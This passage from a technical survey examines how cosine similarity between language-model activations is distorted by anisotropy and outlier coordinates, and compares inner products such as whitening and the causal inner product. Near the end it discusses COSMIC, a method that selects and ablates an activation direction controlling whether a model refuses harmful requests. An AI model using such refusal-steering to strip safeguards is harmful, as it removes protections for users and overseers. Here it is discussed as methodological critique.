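where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. The typical squared length of each vector is $\sum_i \lambda_i$. Dividing the root mean square of the dot product by this length gives the approximate spread of the cosine:

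$$\text{sd}(\cos) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i \lambda_i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{PR}}} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

PR is the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions. It is 1 if a single direction carries all the variance and $d$ if all directions share it equally (*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, 2026). In the second case, the formula reduces to the isotropic null.

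A single moderately large coordinate can greatly increase the spread of cosines. Suppose one of 4,096 independent coordinates carries 10% of the variance and the others share the rest equally. The participation ratio drops from 4,096 to 98, and the estimated spread rises from 0.016 to 0.10. An exact calculation for Gaussian data gives 0.09. The estimate is slightly too high because it treats all vectors as equally long. Vectors with a large value on the outlier coordinate are longer, which limits their cosines.

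Nearly all of this spread comes from the one coordinate, so a wider model doesn't help. With 16,384 coordinates, the isotropic null shrinks to 0.008, but a coordinate with 10% of the variance still gives a spread of about 0.1. The distribution also has heavier tails than a Gaussian, because the product of two outlier values dominates the dot product. More than 1% of unrelated pairs fall beyond three standard deviations, against 0.3% for a Gaussian. So even with the right spread, a Gaussian threshold makes chance results look rarer than they are.

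The correction also assumes that both vectors come from the same uneven distribution. If we compare activations with a fixed direction $v$ of length 1, the spread of the cosine similarities is about $\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v / \text{tr}\,\Sigma}$, the square root of the share of variance along $v$. In the example, this is 0.32 for the outlier axis and 0.015 for any direction perpendicular to it, so the two need different thresholds.

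In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of null can matter. They compared the vectors that adjacent layers of Llama 3.1 8B add to the residual stream, and counted a cosine of −0.1 or lower as one layer partly reversing the previous one. Under the isotropic null, a cosine of −0.1 is already six standard deviations from zero. Under a null that draws the two vectors independently from the distributions the layers actually produce, a typical reversal, with a cosine of around −0.2, is only about three standard deviations out. Such reversals are still unusual, but much less so than the isotropic null suggests.

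A sign-flip test avoids estimating the covariance. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested whether many difference vectors share a direction. Because embeddings can be anisotropic, they used the isotropic null only as an idealised reference and added a check that randomly reversed the sign of each vector. Reversing a vector leaves $xx^\top$ unchanged, so the flipped data keep the same uneven spread around zero, but any shared direction averages out. The test also gives the same result in every rotated basis.

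### How uneven real activations are

Published measurements vary widely between models, layers and tokens. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured three open models on tokens from the text of a request. As a baseline for unrelated directions, Reblitz-Richardson also drew random vectors from a Gaussian with the measured covariance and computed their cosines.

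| Model | Variance share of the largest coordinate | Participation ratio | 95th percentile of the absolute cosine | Participation ratio after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0 | 0.995 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 1.5 | 0.90 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 43 | 0.26 | 94 |

For OLMo-3, the formula predicts a spread of 0.15. If the cosines were Gaussian, 95% of them would lie within 0.30 of zero, which is close to the measured 0.26. For Qwen, the measured covariance makes even a cosine of 0.95 unremarkable, so no cosine between raw directions could stand out against the null distribution.

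The Qwen figures look like another case of several outlier coordinates forming one direction. A participation ratio of 1.0 means that a single direction carries nearly all the variance, but the largest coordinate carries only 59%. If both figures describe the same activations, most of the other 41% must be on other coordinates that contribute to the same direction. Deleting the largest coordinate would then leave data that still vary almost entirely along one direction. Reblitz-Richardson's statement that one "dim" carries essentially all the variance can therefore be true only of a direction, not of a single coordinate.

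Other measurements look less extreme. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) examined the last layer of eight models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The largest coordinate carried about 9% of the variance on average (range 1% to 17%), and the top five carried about 19%, so the 10% in the worked example is ordinary for a last layer. Variance can also be uneven in other ways. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* reports a participation ratio of 31 for the final layer of a Qwen3 model with 1,024 coordinates, which implies a spread of 0.18, about six times the isotropic value.

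Chakraborty and colleagues also tested whether the participation ratio merely reflects outlier coordinates. They clipped the five highest-variance coordinates at three standard deviations, and the ratio hardly changed. But clipping only affects rare extreme values, so a coordinate that varies widely on every token keeps nearly all its variance. The test therefore doesn't show that such coordinates have little influence on the ratio.

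Chakraborty and colleagues found that one direction carried essentially all the variance in the middle layers of every model. The first token of each text may be enough to cause this. Suppose one token in 100 has a massive activation of length 2,290, as in the previous section's example, and everything else is unit-variance noise in 4,096 coordinates. The participation ratio of the pooled data is then 1.2, and the formula predicts a spread of more than 0.9. But the cosines between the other 99 tokens are near 0, because those tokens are unrelated noise.

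The formula fails here because it assumes that the vectors have similar lengths. The massive activation also distorts centring. It shifts the pooled mean by 23 units, so subtracting that mean adds the same component to every ordinary token and raises their average cosine from 0 to 0.11. Researchers should therefore exclude tokens with massive activations before estimating a mean or covariance, unless they want to study them. Reblitz-Richardson left out attention sinks when estimating the standard deviations used for standardising.

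### What alignment does contribute

Uneven variance can exist without outlier coordinates in real models too. Reblitz-Richardson also measured the control token at the end of the prompt. In OLMo-3, the largest coordinate carried only 0.2% of the variance at this token, so no single coordinate looked unusual. But the participation ratio was 14.7, compared with 43 on ordinary text tokens.

To test where the unevenness comes from, Reblitz-Richardson permuted the values of each coordinate independently across 240 texts. This preserves the variance of every coordinate but destroys the correlations between them. The participation ratio rose to about 220, close to the maximum of 239 possible with 240 texts. It would have stayed low if a few coordinates with large variances had caused the original low value. The variance was therefore concentrated in directions that spread over many coordinates,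 as in the rotated version of the worked example.

Standardising therefore helped much less at this token, raising the participation ratio only from 14.7 to 20.3, whereas on Qwen's text tokens it raised it from 1.0 to 39. The difference comes from how closely the dominant direction aligns with the coordinate axes. When a dominant direction lies on a few coordinates, researchers can find it with a histogram or a kurtosis test and weaken it by rescaling or deleting those coordinates. When it is spread across many coordinates, they need methods that work in any basis, such as centring, PCA or whitening. But whitening requires estimating a full covariance matrix, which has more than 8 million separate entries for 4,096 coordinates, while standardising needs only 4,096 standard deviations.

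Alignment can also matter when researchers train something on the activations, because Adam, unlike SGD, depends on the basis. If they train a linear probe (a classifier that reads a single direction) with SGD from zero, rotating the activations rotates the learned direction with them, and the predictions stay the same. With Adam, the direction learned by the time training stops may not rotate with the activations, so the predictions can change. The same applies to sparse autoencoders, which researchers usually train with Adam.

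## How outliers distort cosine similarity between activations

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured cosine similarity between activations in GPT-2, BERT and ELMo, an older model that is not a transformer. For each layer, Ethayarajh averaged the cosines between the activations of words picked at random from different sentences. The average would be 0 if the activations were isotropic. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer.

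Ethayarajh concluded that the activations occupy a narrow cone, and that this is inherent to processing words in context, or at least a by-product of it. Ethayarajh also measured "self-similarity", the average cosine between occurrences of the same word in different sentences, and subtracted the average cosine between random words to correct for the cone. The corrected score fell in higher layers, which seemed to show that these layers represent words in a more context-specific way.

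A cosine can't exceed 1, so subtracting the average cosine between random words limits the corrected score to 1 minus that average. The maximum is 0.4 where random words average 0.6, and close to 0 in GPT-2's last layer. Ethayarajh calls the activations there "almost maximally context-specific", but their corrected score would be close to 0 even if every word had exactly the same vector in every sentence.

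The paper's best-known result is also doubtful. It is that a fixed vector for each word can explain less than 5% of the variance in that word's activations, again after subtracting a baseline. By the published formula, the share before this subtraction should be at least about as large as the word's self-similarity, which is above 0.6 in GPT-2's middle layers, but the reported share is around 30%. One possible reason is that the calculation first subtracted each word's mean activation, which would remove what a fixed vector is supposed to capture.

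The average cosine between random activations also differs between newer models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the last token's activation across prompts and finds an average cosine of around 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model, but 0.8 for Pythia. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore high for the Llama and Mistral models but below average for Pythia.

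### Splitting the average by coordinate

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, worked out which coordinates produce these averages. The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{x_i\,y_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The contribution of coordinate $i$ is the average of term $i$ over random pairs of tokens, and its share is that contribution divided by the average cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel measured these shares in four transformers (GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet), each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates, using 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The table shows some of the most anisotropic layers and, for comparison, Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

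| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Share of top coordinate | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 0.64 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.89 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.51 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.75 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Word2Vec | – | 0.13 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

In every transformer that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, one to three coordinates account for most of the average cosine similarity between activations. When they removed the top five, the average was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. They also repeated Ethayarajh's self-similarity measurement without these coordinates and found that occurrences of the same word were much more similar to each other than random words were in all layers, including the last ones.

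They conclude that anisotropy is not a global property of the space, but this conclusion needs a qualification because their test depends on the basis. For independently drawn tokens, coordinate $i$ contributes $m_i^2$ to the average cosine, where $m$ is the mean of the activations after scaling each to length 1. A random rotation of XLNet's activations would preserve the average cosine of 0.98 but spread $m$ over all 768 coordinates. The largest share of the average cosine from any one coordinate would then be about 1.5%, so by their test the rotated model's anisotropy would be global.

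### Which pairs look similar

A coordinate with a huge variance can determine which pairs of tokens have the most similar activations, even if its mean is zero. A high mean isn't necessarily a problem, because a constant that all tokens share hardly changes which pairs are most similar.

Timkey and van Schijndel also measured how well cosines computed without the top coordinates predict the original ones. With one coordinate removed, the cosines in layer 11 of BERT explained only 4.6% of the variance in the originals, compared with 99.8% for Word2Vec. So the pairs that look similar in BERT's full space are mostly not the ones that look similar in the other 767 coordinates. In GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% with one coordinate removed and 23% with three removed. The 23% is less certain because, for every transformer, the paper reports the same value with three coordinates removed as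 with five, which looks like a copying error.

The outlier coordinates respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the activations of two first-position tokens have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa for tokens elsewhere. RoBERTa's inputs usually begin with the same start marker, so its high similarity is less surprising, but GPT-2's first token can be any word.

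A similarity score can therefore reflect position or punctuation when researchers read it as meaning. Suppose they want to know whether GPT-2 represents the word "Paris" differently in news and in fiction, and the news texts happen to begin with the word. The news occurrences will look almost identical to each other and quite different from the fiction ones, as would happen with any other word in the same positions.

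Vision models show a similar effect. Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers*, took the token with the largest entry from each of 64 images in SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. These tokens had an average cosine of 0.89 across images, against 0.26 for ordinary tokens, although outlier tokens usually come from uninformative patches of background. The measurements come from the hidden layer of an MLP, where the choice of coordinates matters anyway, but the paper also proves a result that explains the effect and applies to any vectors. If we add a number $C$ to the same coordinate of two vectors, their cosine approaches 1 as $C$ grows, whatever their other entries are, and if we add it to a different coordinate of each, the cosine approaches 0.

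A shared entry can produce a high cosine similarity without being very extreme. If the remaining parts of the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, a shared entry 2.8 times the length of either part gives a cosine similarity of 0.89.

A massive activation can also keep the cosine between layers high when the rest of the vector changes. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) follows several earlier papers in treating a cosine above 0.95 between successive layers as a sign that the later one contributes little, and labels such layers "idle". But if a token has a massive activation of length 2,290 and unit-variance noise in 4,096 coordinates, a layer could replace all of the noise with new, unrelated values and the cosine between its input and output would still be 0.999. A high cosine is better evidence of redundancy if it persists after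 the dominant component is removed.

### Averaging over tokens

Researchers often compare whole texts by averaging each text's activations over all its tokens, but one token can dominate this average. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the cosine similarity between such averages was about 1.000 for essentially any two words, even random ones, until the researchers left out the first position.

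Leaving it out doesn't remove a second problem, which Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive from the shared mean. Averaging $n$ independent tokens preserves the mean activation $\mu$ but shrinks the random part by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. For unrelated texts with $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine is therefore about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + \rho/m)(1 + \rho/n)}} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \rho = \frac{\text{tr}\,\Sigma}{\|\mu\|^2}$$

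If single tokens have an average cosine of 0.5, then $\rho = 1$. The cosine between two unrelated texts then increases with their length, from 0.91 at 10 tokens each to 0.99 at 100 tokens each.

Averaging token vectors helps explain why sentence vectors can look even more alike than single-token vectors. The average cosine similarity of 0.885 between tokens in GPT-2's last layer implies 0.991 between averages of 15 tokens. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured 0.996 between random sentences.

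Mitra and Kumar tested the effect on 164 programming problems, each with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Earlier work had reported that models represent other programming languages similarly to Python. In four code models, the ratio of the shortest solution's length to the longest solution's length explained 52% to 75% of the variation in this similarity across problems. For translated sentences in Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variation in cosine similarity for English and French, and 33% for English and German.

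Shorter texts have lower cosines under their formula, so compact code should make Python look less similar to the other languages, not more similar as they infer. Length may explain why the resemblance varies between problems, but it can't explain why Python looks close overall. They also say that the effect grows with anisotropy, but it is largest at intermediate levels because $\rho$ shrinks as the shared mean grows. Cosines that already average 0.99 between single tokens have almost no room to rise.

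Mitra and Kumar recommend linear CKA on matched tokens instead, where length explained less than 1% of the variation for the translated sentences. CKA was 0.9997 for both language pairs, which they interpret as genuine convergence between languages. But a single matched token with a massive activation in both texts would be enough to produce such a value, so the result needs to be checked without the first position.

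### Standardising and human judgements

To test whether outliers hide information about meaning, Timkey and van Schijndel computed the rank correlation between cosines and people's ratings of how similar two words are. They used 4,577 word pairs from four standard datasets and averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 sentences.

Earlier research had found that the last layers of these models barely agree with human ratings, and some researchers took this as evidence that late layers lose general word meaning. After standardising, the late layers agreed with the ratings at least as well as the middle layers did. Standardising was the most successful correction and helped everywhere except in BERT's early layers.

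Subtracting only the mean also helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier coordinates have a very large variance as well as a large mean. Removing the mean and the top seven principal components generally worked well but left poor agreement in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Rank correlation between activations did better than plain cosine similarity in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising did.

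These results concern the meaning of words in isolation, because averaging over hundreds of sentences removes most of what context adds. They don't show that standardised cosines are a good measure of how two particular occurrences differ.

### When rank measures help

Parupudi tested 19 similarity measures on sentences instead of words, using 19 encoders (models that turn a text into one vector) and seven datasets of labelled sentence pairs. Parupudi calls an encoder "crowded" if its largest coordinate carries more than 1% of the variance. The table shows the average rank correlation between similarity scores and labels.

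| Similarity measure | Nine crowded encoders | Ten other encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Rank correlation between vectors | 0.377 | 0.602 |
| Cosine without the top ten principal directions | 0.417 | 0.588 |

Rank correlation helped only the crowded encoders, and removing the dominant directions helped them more. Removing ten random directions barely changed the advantage of the alternative measures, so the improvement doesn't come merely from using fewer dimensions. For the other encoders, removing the dominant directions slightly worsened the scores, which suggests those directions carried useful information.

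The study also confirms that a high average cosine is a poor sign that outliers are distorting cosine similarity. Random pairs of sentences have an average cosine of 0.70 in E5-large, an encoder trained for cosine comparisons, and 0.57 in Qwen2.5-7B. Yet no other measure beat cosine by a useful margin for E5-large, while the best alternative beat it by 0.067 for Qwen. The largest coordinate accounts for 0.2% of the variance in E5-large and 15% in Qwen. Across all 19 encoders, this share correlated at 0.95 with the gain from the best alternative measure, compared with 0.69 for the average cosine. Without GPT-2, an extreme case, the 0.95 drops to 0.91.

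Rank correlation is robust to a dominant direction only when that direction lies on a few axes. Rotating the crowded encoders should therefore eliminate most of the 0.053 gain from rank correlation, but it wouldn't affect the gain from removing principal directions.

### Should outliers count?

All these corrections reduce the weight of the outliers, which would be a mistake if the outliers carry information that the model uses. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) raise this objection in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*. They fine-tuned eight models on five binary classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Then they tried to predict the answer by checking only whether the coordinate with the highest variance was above or below a threshold.

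In GPT-2, this single coordinate scored almost as well as the full model on average (79.7 compared with 81.9). On film reviews, it scored 91.7 and the full model scored 91.8. The coordinate fell much further below the full model in BERT (69.4 compared with 83.6) and RoBERTa (71.2 compared with 88.2), although other outlier coordinates sometimes did well in those models. On one task, BERT's fifth-largest outlier scored less than 1% below the full model.

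These results show that outlier coordinates can carry information, but the measurements come from models that had just been trained to separate two classes. That training may have caused a coordinate that already had high variance to encode the class, so the results don't show that the coordinate distinguished positive from negative reviews beforehand.

Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers of language models and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the final layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's effect on the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT, and zeroing an outlier often did change the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary coordinate. The result may not hold for newer models, since Macocco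 and colleagues found that deleting all last-layer outliers together lowered accuracy considerably in most of the models they tested.

Whether outliers should influence cosine similarity depends on what the score is for. Rudman and colleagues trained GPT-2 on film reviews. If the model's outlier coordinate dominates the cosine, two positive reviews will look similar even if one is about a western and the other about a musical. That is useful for predicting whether the classifier will treat the reviews alike, but not for finding reviews of similar films. Standardising the coordinates would give a better score for finding similar films, but it gives every coordinate equal weight, including those the model hardly uses. Neither the raw nor the standardised cosine weights coordinates by their effect on the model's output.

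## Which inner product to use

Any way of weighting coordinates before taking a cosine amounts to choosing an inner product, the rule that determines lengths and angles. A symmetric positive-definite matrix $M$ defines an inner product $x^\top M y$, and the cosine that goes with it is

$$\cos_M(x, y) = \frac{x^\top M y}{\sqrt{x^\top M x}\,\sqrt{y^\top M y}}$$

Setting $M = I$ gives the ordinary cosine. If $M = A^\top A$, then $\cos_M$ is the ordinary cosine after multiplying both vectors by $A$. For centred activations, standardising corresponds to a diagonal $M$ with entries $1/\sigma_i^2$, and whitening corresponds to $M = \Sigma^{-1}$.

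Researchers usually compute $M$ from the data or the weights, so it rotates along with them. Whitening, for example, uses the measured covariance, so the whitened cosine is as rotation-invariant as the ordinary one, although the two can give very different answers. Rotation invariance favours the ordinary cosine only if $M$ is fixed, because then only multiples of the identity give the same answer after every rotation.

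### Stretching the space

Suppose a model's last layer has two coordinates, and each token's score is the dot product of the activation with that token's row in the output head. Now suppose we divide the first coordinate of every activation by 4 and multiply the first coordinate of every row by 4.

| | Original | Stretched |
|---|---|---|
| Activation A | (4, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Activation B | (4, −1) | (1, −1) |
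| Row for token 1 | (1, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Row for token 2 | (1, −2) | (4, −2) |
| Scores for A | 6 and 2 | 6 and 2 |
| Scores for B | 2 and 6 | 2 and 6 |
| Cosine of A and B | 0.88 | 0 |
| Cosine of the two rows | −0.6 | 0.6 |

Both versions make the same predictions, but the cosines differ, and one changes sign. For any invertible matrix $A$, multiplying each activation $h$ by $A^{-\top}$ and each row $w$ by $A$ also preserves the predictions, since $(A^{-\top}h)\cdot(Aw) = h \cdot w$.

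RMSNorm prevents such stretches in the residual stream, because it divides by the ordinary length. Coordinates can still be stretched just after the normalisation, since doubling a coordinate's gain and halving the weights that read it doesn't change the model's output. The freedom is greatest inside attention heads. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that one can multiply a head's queries by any invertible matrix and its keys by that matrix's inverse transpose without changing the attention pattern. Rotary position encodings restrict this freedom but don't remove it. No fixed inner product gives the same angles in all these versions, so the cosine between two keys is not determined by the function the model computes. The paper's example is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosines, and so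 could discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function.

In the residual stream, the ordinary cosine at least has the same value in all equivalent models. But RMSNorm uses the ordinary length only to set the overall scale. Later layers may respond very differently to two directions separated by a small angle, or identically to two separated by a large angle.

### When training leaves the scale free

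Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied models that recommend items, such as films, to users. A matrix $X$ has one row per user and one column per item. Training fits two narrower matrices $A$ and $B$ so that $X \approx XAB^\top$. The rows of $B$ are the item embeddings, and the rows of $XA$ are the user embeddings. The dot product of a user embedding and an item embedding predicts how much that user will like that item.

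They compare two common training objectives, which differ only in the penalty on large weights:

$$\|X - XAB^\top\|_F^2 + \lambda\|AB^\top\|_F^2$$

$$\|X - XAB^\top\|_F^2 + \lambda\big(\|XA\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2\big)$$

The first objective depends on $A$ and $B$ only through their product, so for any invertible diagonal matrix $D$, the pair $AD$ and $BD^{-1}$ gives the same predictions and is an equally good solution. The cosines between items, however, depend on $D$. If the embeddings have as many coordinates as there are items, one choice of $D$ makes all items perpendicular to each other, while another gives quite different similarities.

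The second objective penalises the two matrices separately, which fixes the scale of each coordinate and leaves only rotations free. The cosines are then unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity in meaning. They simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, then plotted the item cosines under three choices of $D$ and under the second objective. The plots looked very different, but Steck and colleagues didn't score how well each version recovered the clusters.

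The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but don't test this. Transformers usually train with weight decay, which penalises each matrix separately, as the second objective does. Training therefore probably settles on a particular scaling, but the penalty, which has no direct connection to meaning, influences that scaling.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the ambiguity disappears if embeddings must have length 1, because a stretch would change their lengths. This is right if the training objective uses the normalised vectors. Normalising after training on dot products doesn't help, because cosine similarity already normalises the vectors. Steck and colleagues also suggest training on cosines, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

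### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the same freedom in a language model's output head. To choose an inner product, they add the semantic requirement that causally separable concepts be perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

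Finding an inner product with this property directly would require a list of thousands of concepts. They avoid this with an assumption about words drawn at random from the vocabulary: a word's value for one concept is independent of its value for a separable one. For example, learning that a random word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The proof needs only that the values are uncorrelated. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the output head's rows, with every token counted equally, they arrive at

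$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top C^{-1} v$$

for differences $u$ and $v$ between rows. Stretching the rows by $A$ turns $C$ into $ACA^\top$, which cancels the effect on $u$ and $v$, so both versions of a stretched model give the same answer.

The principle determines the inner product only up to one free scale factor for each of the $d$ coordinates, much like the matrix $D$ in recommender models. Park, Choe and Veitch set these factors to 1 without a principled reason. Other values would keep the separable concepts perpendicular but change the angles between other directions.

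They tested the result on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. Each concept's direction was the average difference over 4 to 63 word pairs, such as "king" and "queen". For all but one concept, pairs left out of the average aligned with the concept's direction much better than random pairs did. Under the causal inner product, most separable concepts had nearly perpendicular directions. The ordinary inner product also gave mostly perpendicular directions in this model, with exceptions such as the direction from frequent to infrequent words. The choice mattered more in Gemma-2B, where the ordinary inner product failed to reflect meaning and the causal one still did.

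They also added $C^{-1}u$ to last-layer activations, where $u$ was the direction from male to female. This raised the score of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the score of "King" relative to "king". They tested this on 15 prompts, which gives no more evidence for the inner product than one prompt would. The added vector changes the difference between two words' scores by its dot product with the difference between their unembedding rows, which is the same for every prompt.

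Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to categories such as animals. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the paper's findings that directions are perpendicular are trivially true in high dimensions. Even the random output head of an untrained model shows the same geometry after whitening.

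This objection also weakens some of the earlier evidence. Unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions have cosines of about 0.016 in size, so finding that two concepts are perpendicular is weak evidence. The similarity between related concepts is also less informative than it looks, because pairs such as "add" to "adding" and "adding" to "added" share a word. The differences $b - a$ and $c - b$ have a cosine of about −0.5 even if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are random vectors. The left-out word pairs are better evidence, because with random vectors they wouldn't line up with the average.

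Researchers still use the method. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), for example, uses it to compare concept directions across languages. But the method applies only to the last layer, and Park, Choe and Veitch leave intermediate layers to future work.

### Comparing activations

The matrix $C^{-1}$ compares directions among the output head's rows. Activations stretch in the opposite way, so the matching inner product for two activations $x$ and $y$ is $x^\top C\,y$. This has a simple interpretation. The dot product of $x$ with a token's row is that token's score, so $x^\top C\,y$ is the covariance between the two activations' scores over the vocabulary, and the cosine is their correlation. In the two-coordinate example it is −1 in both versions, because A favours the first token exactly as much as B favours the second. (With two tokens, it can only be 1 or −1.)

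The table compares this measure with the alternatives. $C_h$ is the covariance of the rows, with each token weighted by its predicted probability at the activation $h$.

| Comparison of activations | $M$ | Changes that don't affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | $I$ | Rotations and uniform rescaling |
| Whitened cosine | $\Sigma^{-1}$ | Any invertible linear map of the activations |
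| Gain-weighted cosine | $\text{diag}(\gamma_i^2)$ | Reordering coordinates, flipping signs and uniform rescaling |
| Correlation of token scores | $C$ | Any invertible map that the output head undoes |
| Local effect on probabilities | $C_h$ | Any invertible map that the output head undoes |

The whitened cosine depends only on how the activations vary, not on what the model does with them. That makes it a poor choice when low-variance directions contain mostly noise. Suppose two activations agree on 100 coordinates with a standard deviation of 10 and have unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the other 3,996. Their ordinary cosine is about 0.996. Whitening gives all 4,096 coordinates the same variance, which lowers the cosine to about 0.02.

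Whitening also doesn't remove every kind of outlier. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) points out that whitening equalises variances but can't make higher moments, such as kurtosis, the same in every direction. A huge value that occurs on one token in 10,000 is still about 100 standard deviations from the mean after whitening. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, two tokens with this value would have a cosine of about 0.7 even if they had nothing else in common.

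Weighting the cosine by the normalisation gains seems closer to what the model does, since each coordinate is multiplied by its gain before the next layer reads it. But the split between gains and reading weights is arbitrary. Folding the gains into the reading weights sets every gain to 1 and turns the gain-weighted cosine into the ordinary cosine, so the result can change even though the model computes the same function. Gain-weighting alone may also increase the influence of outlier coordinates if they have the largest gains, as they seem to in Qwen3-4B. We can avoid the dependence on folding by including the reading matrix and comparing $W_{\text{in}}(\gamma \odot \hat{x})$, which is what the layer receives. If the reader is the output head and we subtract the average score over the vocabulary, the cosine is the correlation of token scores.

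A more direct approach is to ask how much the predictions differ. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if two activations predict the same probabilities for every token. For a small change $\delta$ to an activation $h$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_h \,\|\, P_{h+\delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top C_h\,\delta$$

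They criticise the causal inner product, which three of them developed, because it relies on score differences rather than probabilities. Changing the score of "the" can change the probability of "queen" even if the score difference between "queen" and "king" stays the same. The matrix $C$ also gives a rare word fragment as much weight as "the", while $C_h$ weights tokens by how likely they are in context.

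However, $C_h$ changes with the activation, so no single inner product covers all activations. $C_h$ also ignores directions that don't matter for the current prediction. For example, if a model gives nearly all the probability to "father" and "uncle", changing the activation slightly along the direction from male to female barely affects the output, so $C_h$ assigns that direction almost no length. When Park, Nief and colleagues use $C_h$ for steering, they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to make it invertible, so their method falls back on the ordinary inner product in the ignored directions.

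Their experiments suggest that the choice matters in practice. They steered Gemma-3-4B from verbs such as "maintain" towards third-person forms such as "maintains". Adding a probe's weights directly to the activation shifted a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way. Steps that used $C_h$ moved the probability more directly from one verb form to the other. These results concern only the last layer. Activations in earlier layers can affect later tokens through attention, so two of them could lead to the same next-token prediction and still affect later tokens differently.

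### Is cosine agnostic about the structure of the space?

In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) use ordinary cosine similarity to choose a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. They add each candidate direction to the activations on harmless prompts and measure how similar the average activations become to those on harmful prompts. They also remove the direction from the activations on harmful prompts and compare the averages with those on harmless prompts. They then choose the direction with the highest total similarity.

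They describe cosine as "agnostic" about whether the space is linear or affine. In a linear space, a value of zero along a direction means the concept is absent, while in an affine space, absence corresponds to some other baseline and only differences from it are meaningful. They say cosine works for both because it needs no "origin-dependent frame".

This is false for activations. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but adding (10, 10) to both raises their cosine to 0.995. A shift cancels if one compares differences between activations, and Yao and colleagues note that it also cancels if the activations are centred first. COSMIC compares averages without centring them. The claim holds in a weaker sense, because the score depends only on the activations after the edit and so can rank linear and affine edits on the same scale.

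The dependence on the origin also undermines another of their reasons for using cosine. They reject Euclidean distance because it penalises differences in how strongly a behaviour appears. But if two activations share a large mean $\mu$ and differ by a much smaller vector $\Delta$, then

$$1 - \cos \approx \frac{\|\Delta_\perp\|^2}{2\,\|\mu\|^2}$$

where $\Delta_\perp$ is the part of $\Delta$ perpendicular to $\mu$. The cosine then ranks candidates almost as a distance would. Siu and colleagues report unusually high cosines between harmful and harmless prompts in Gemma-2-27B-IT, which a large shared mean could explain. Their method still steered models about as well as earlier ones or better, so the ranking seems to work in practice even though this argument for it fails.

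### Whitening in tests for social bias

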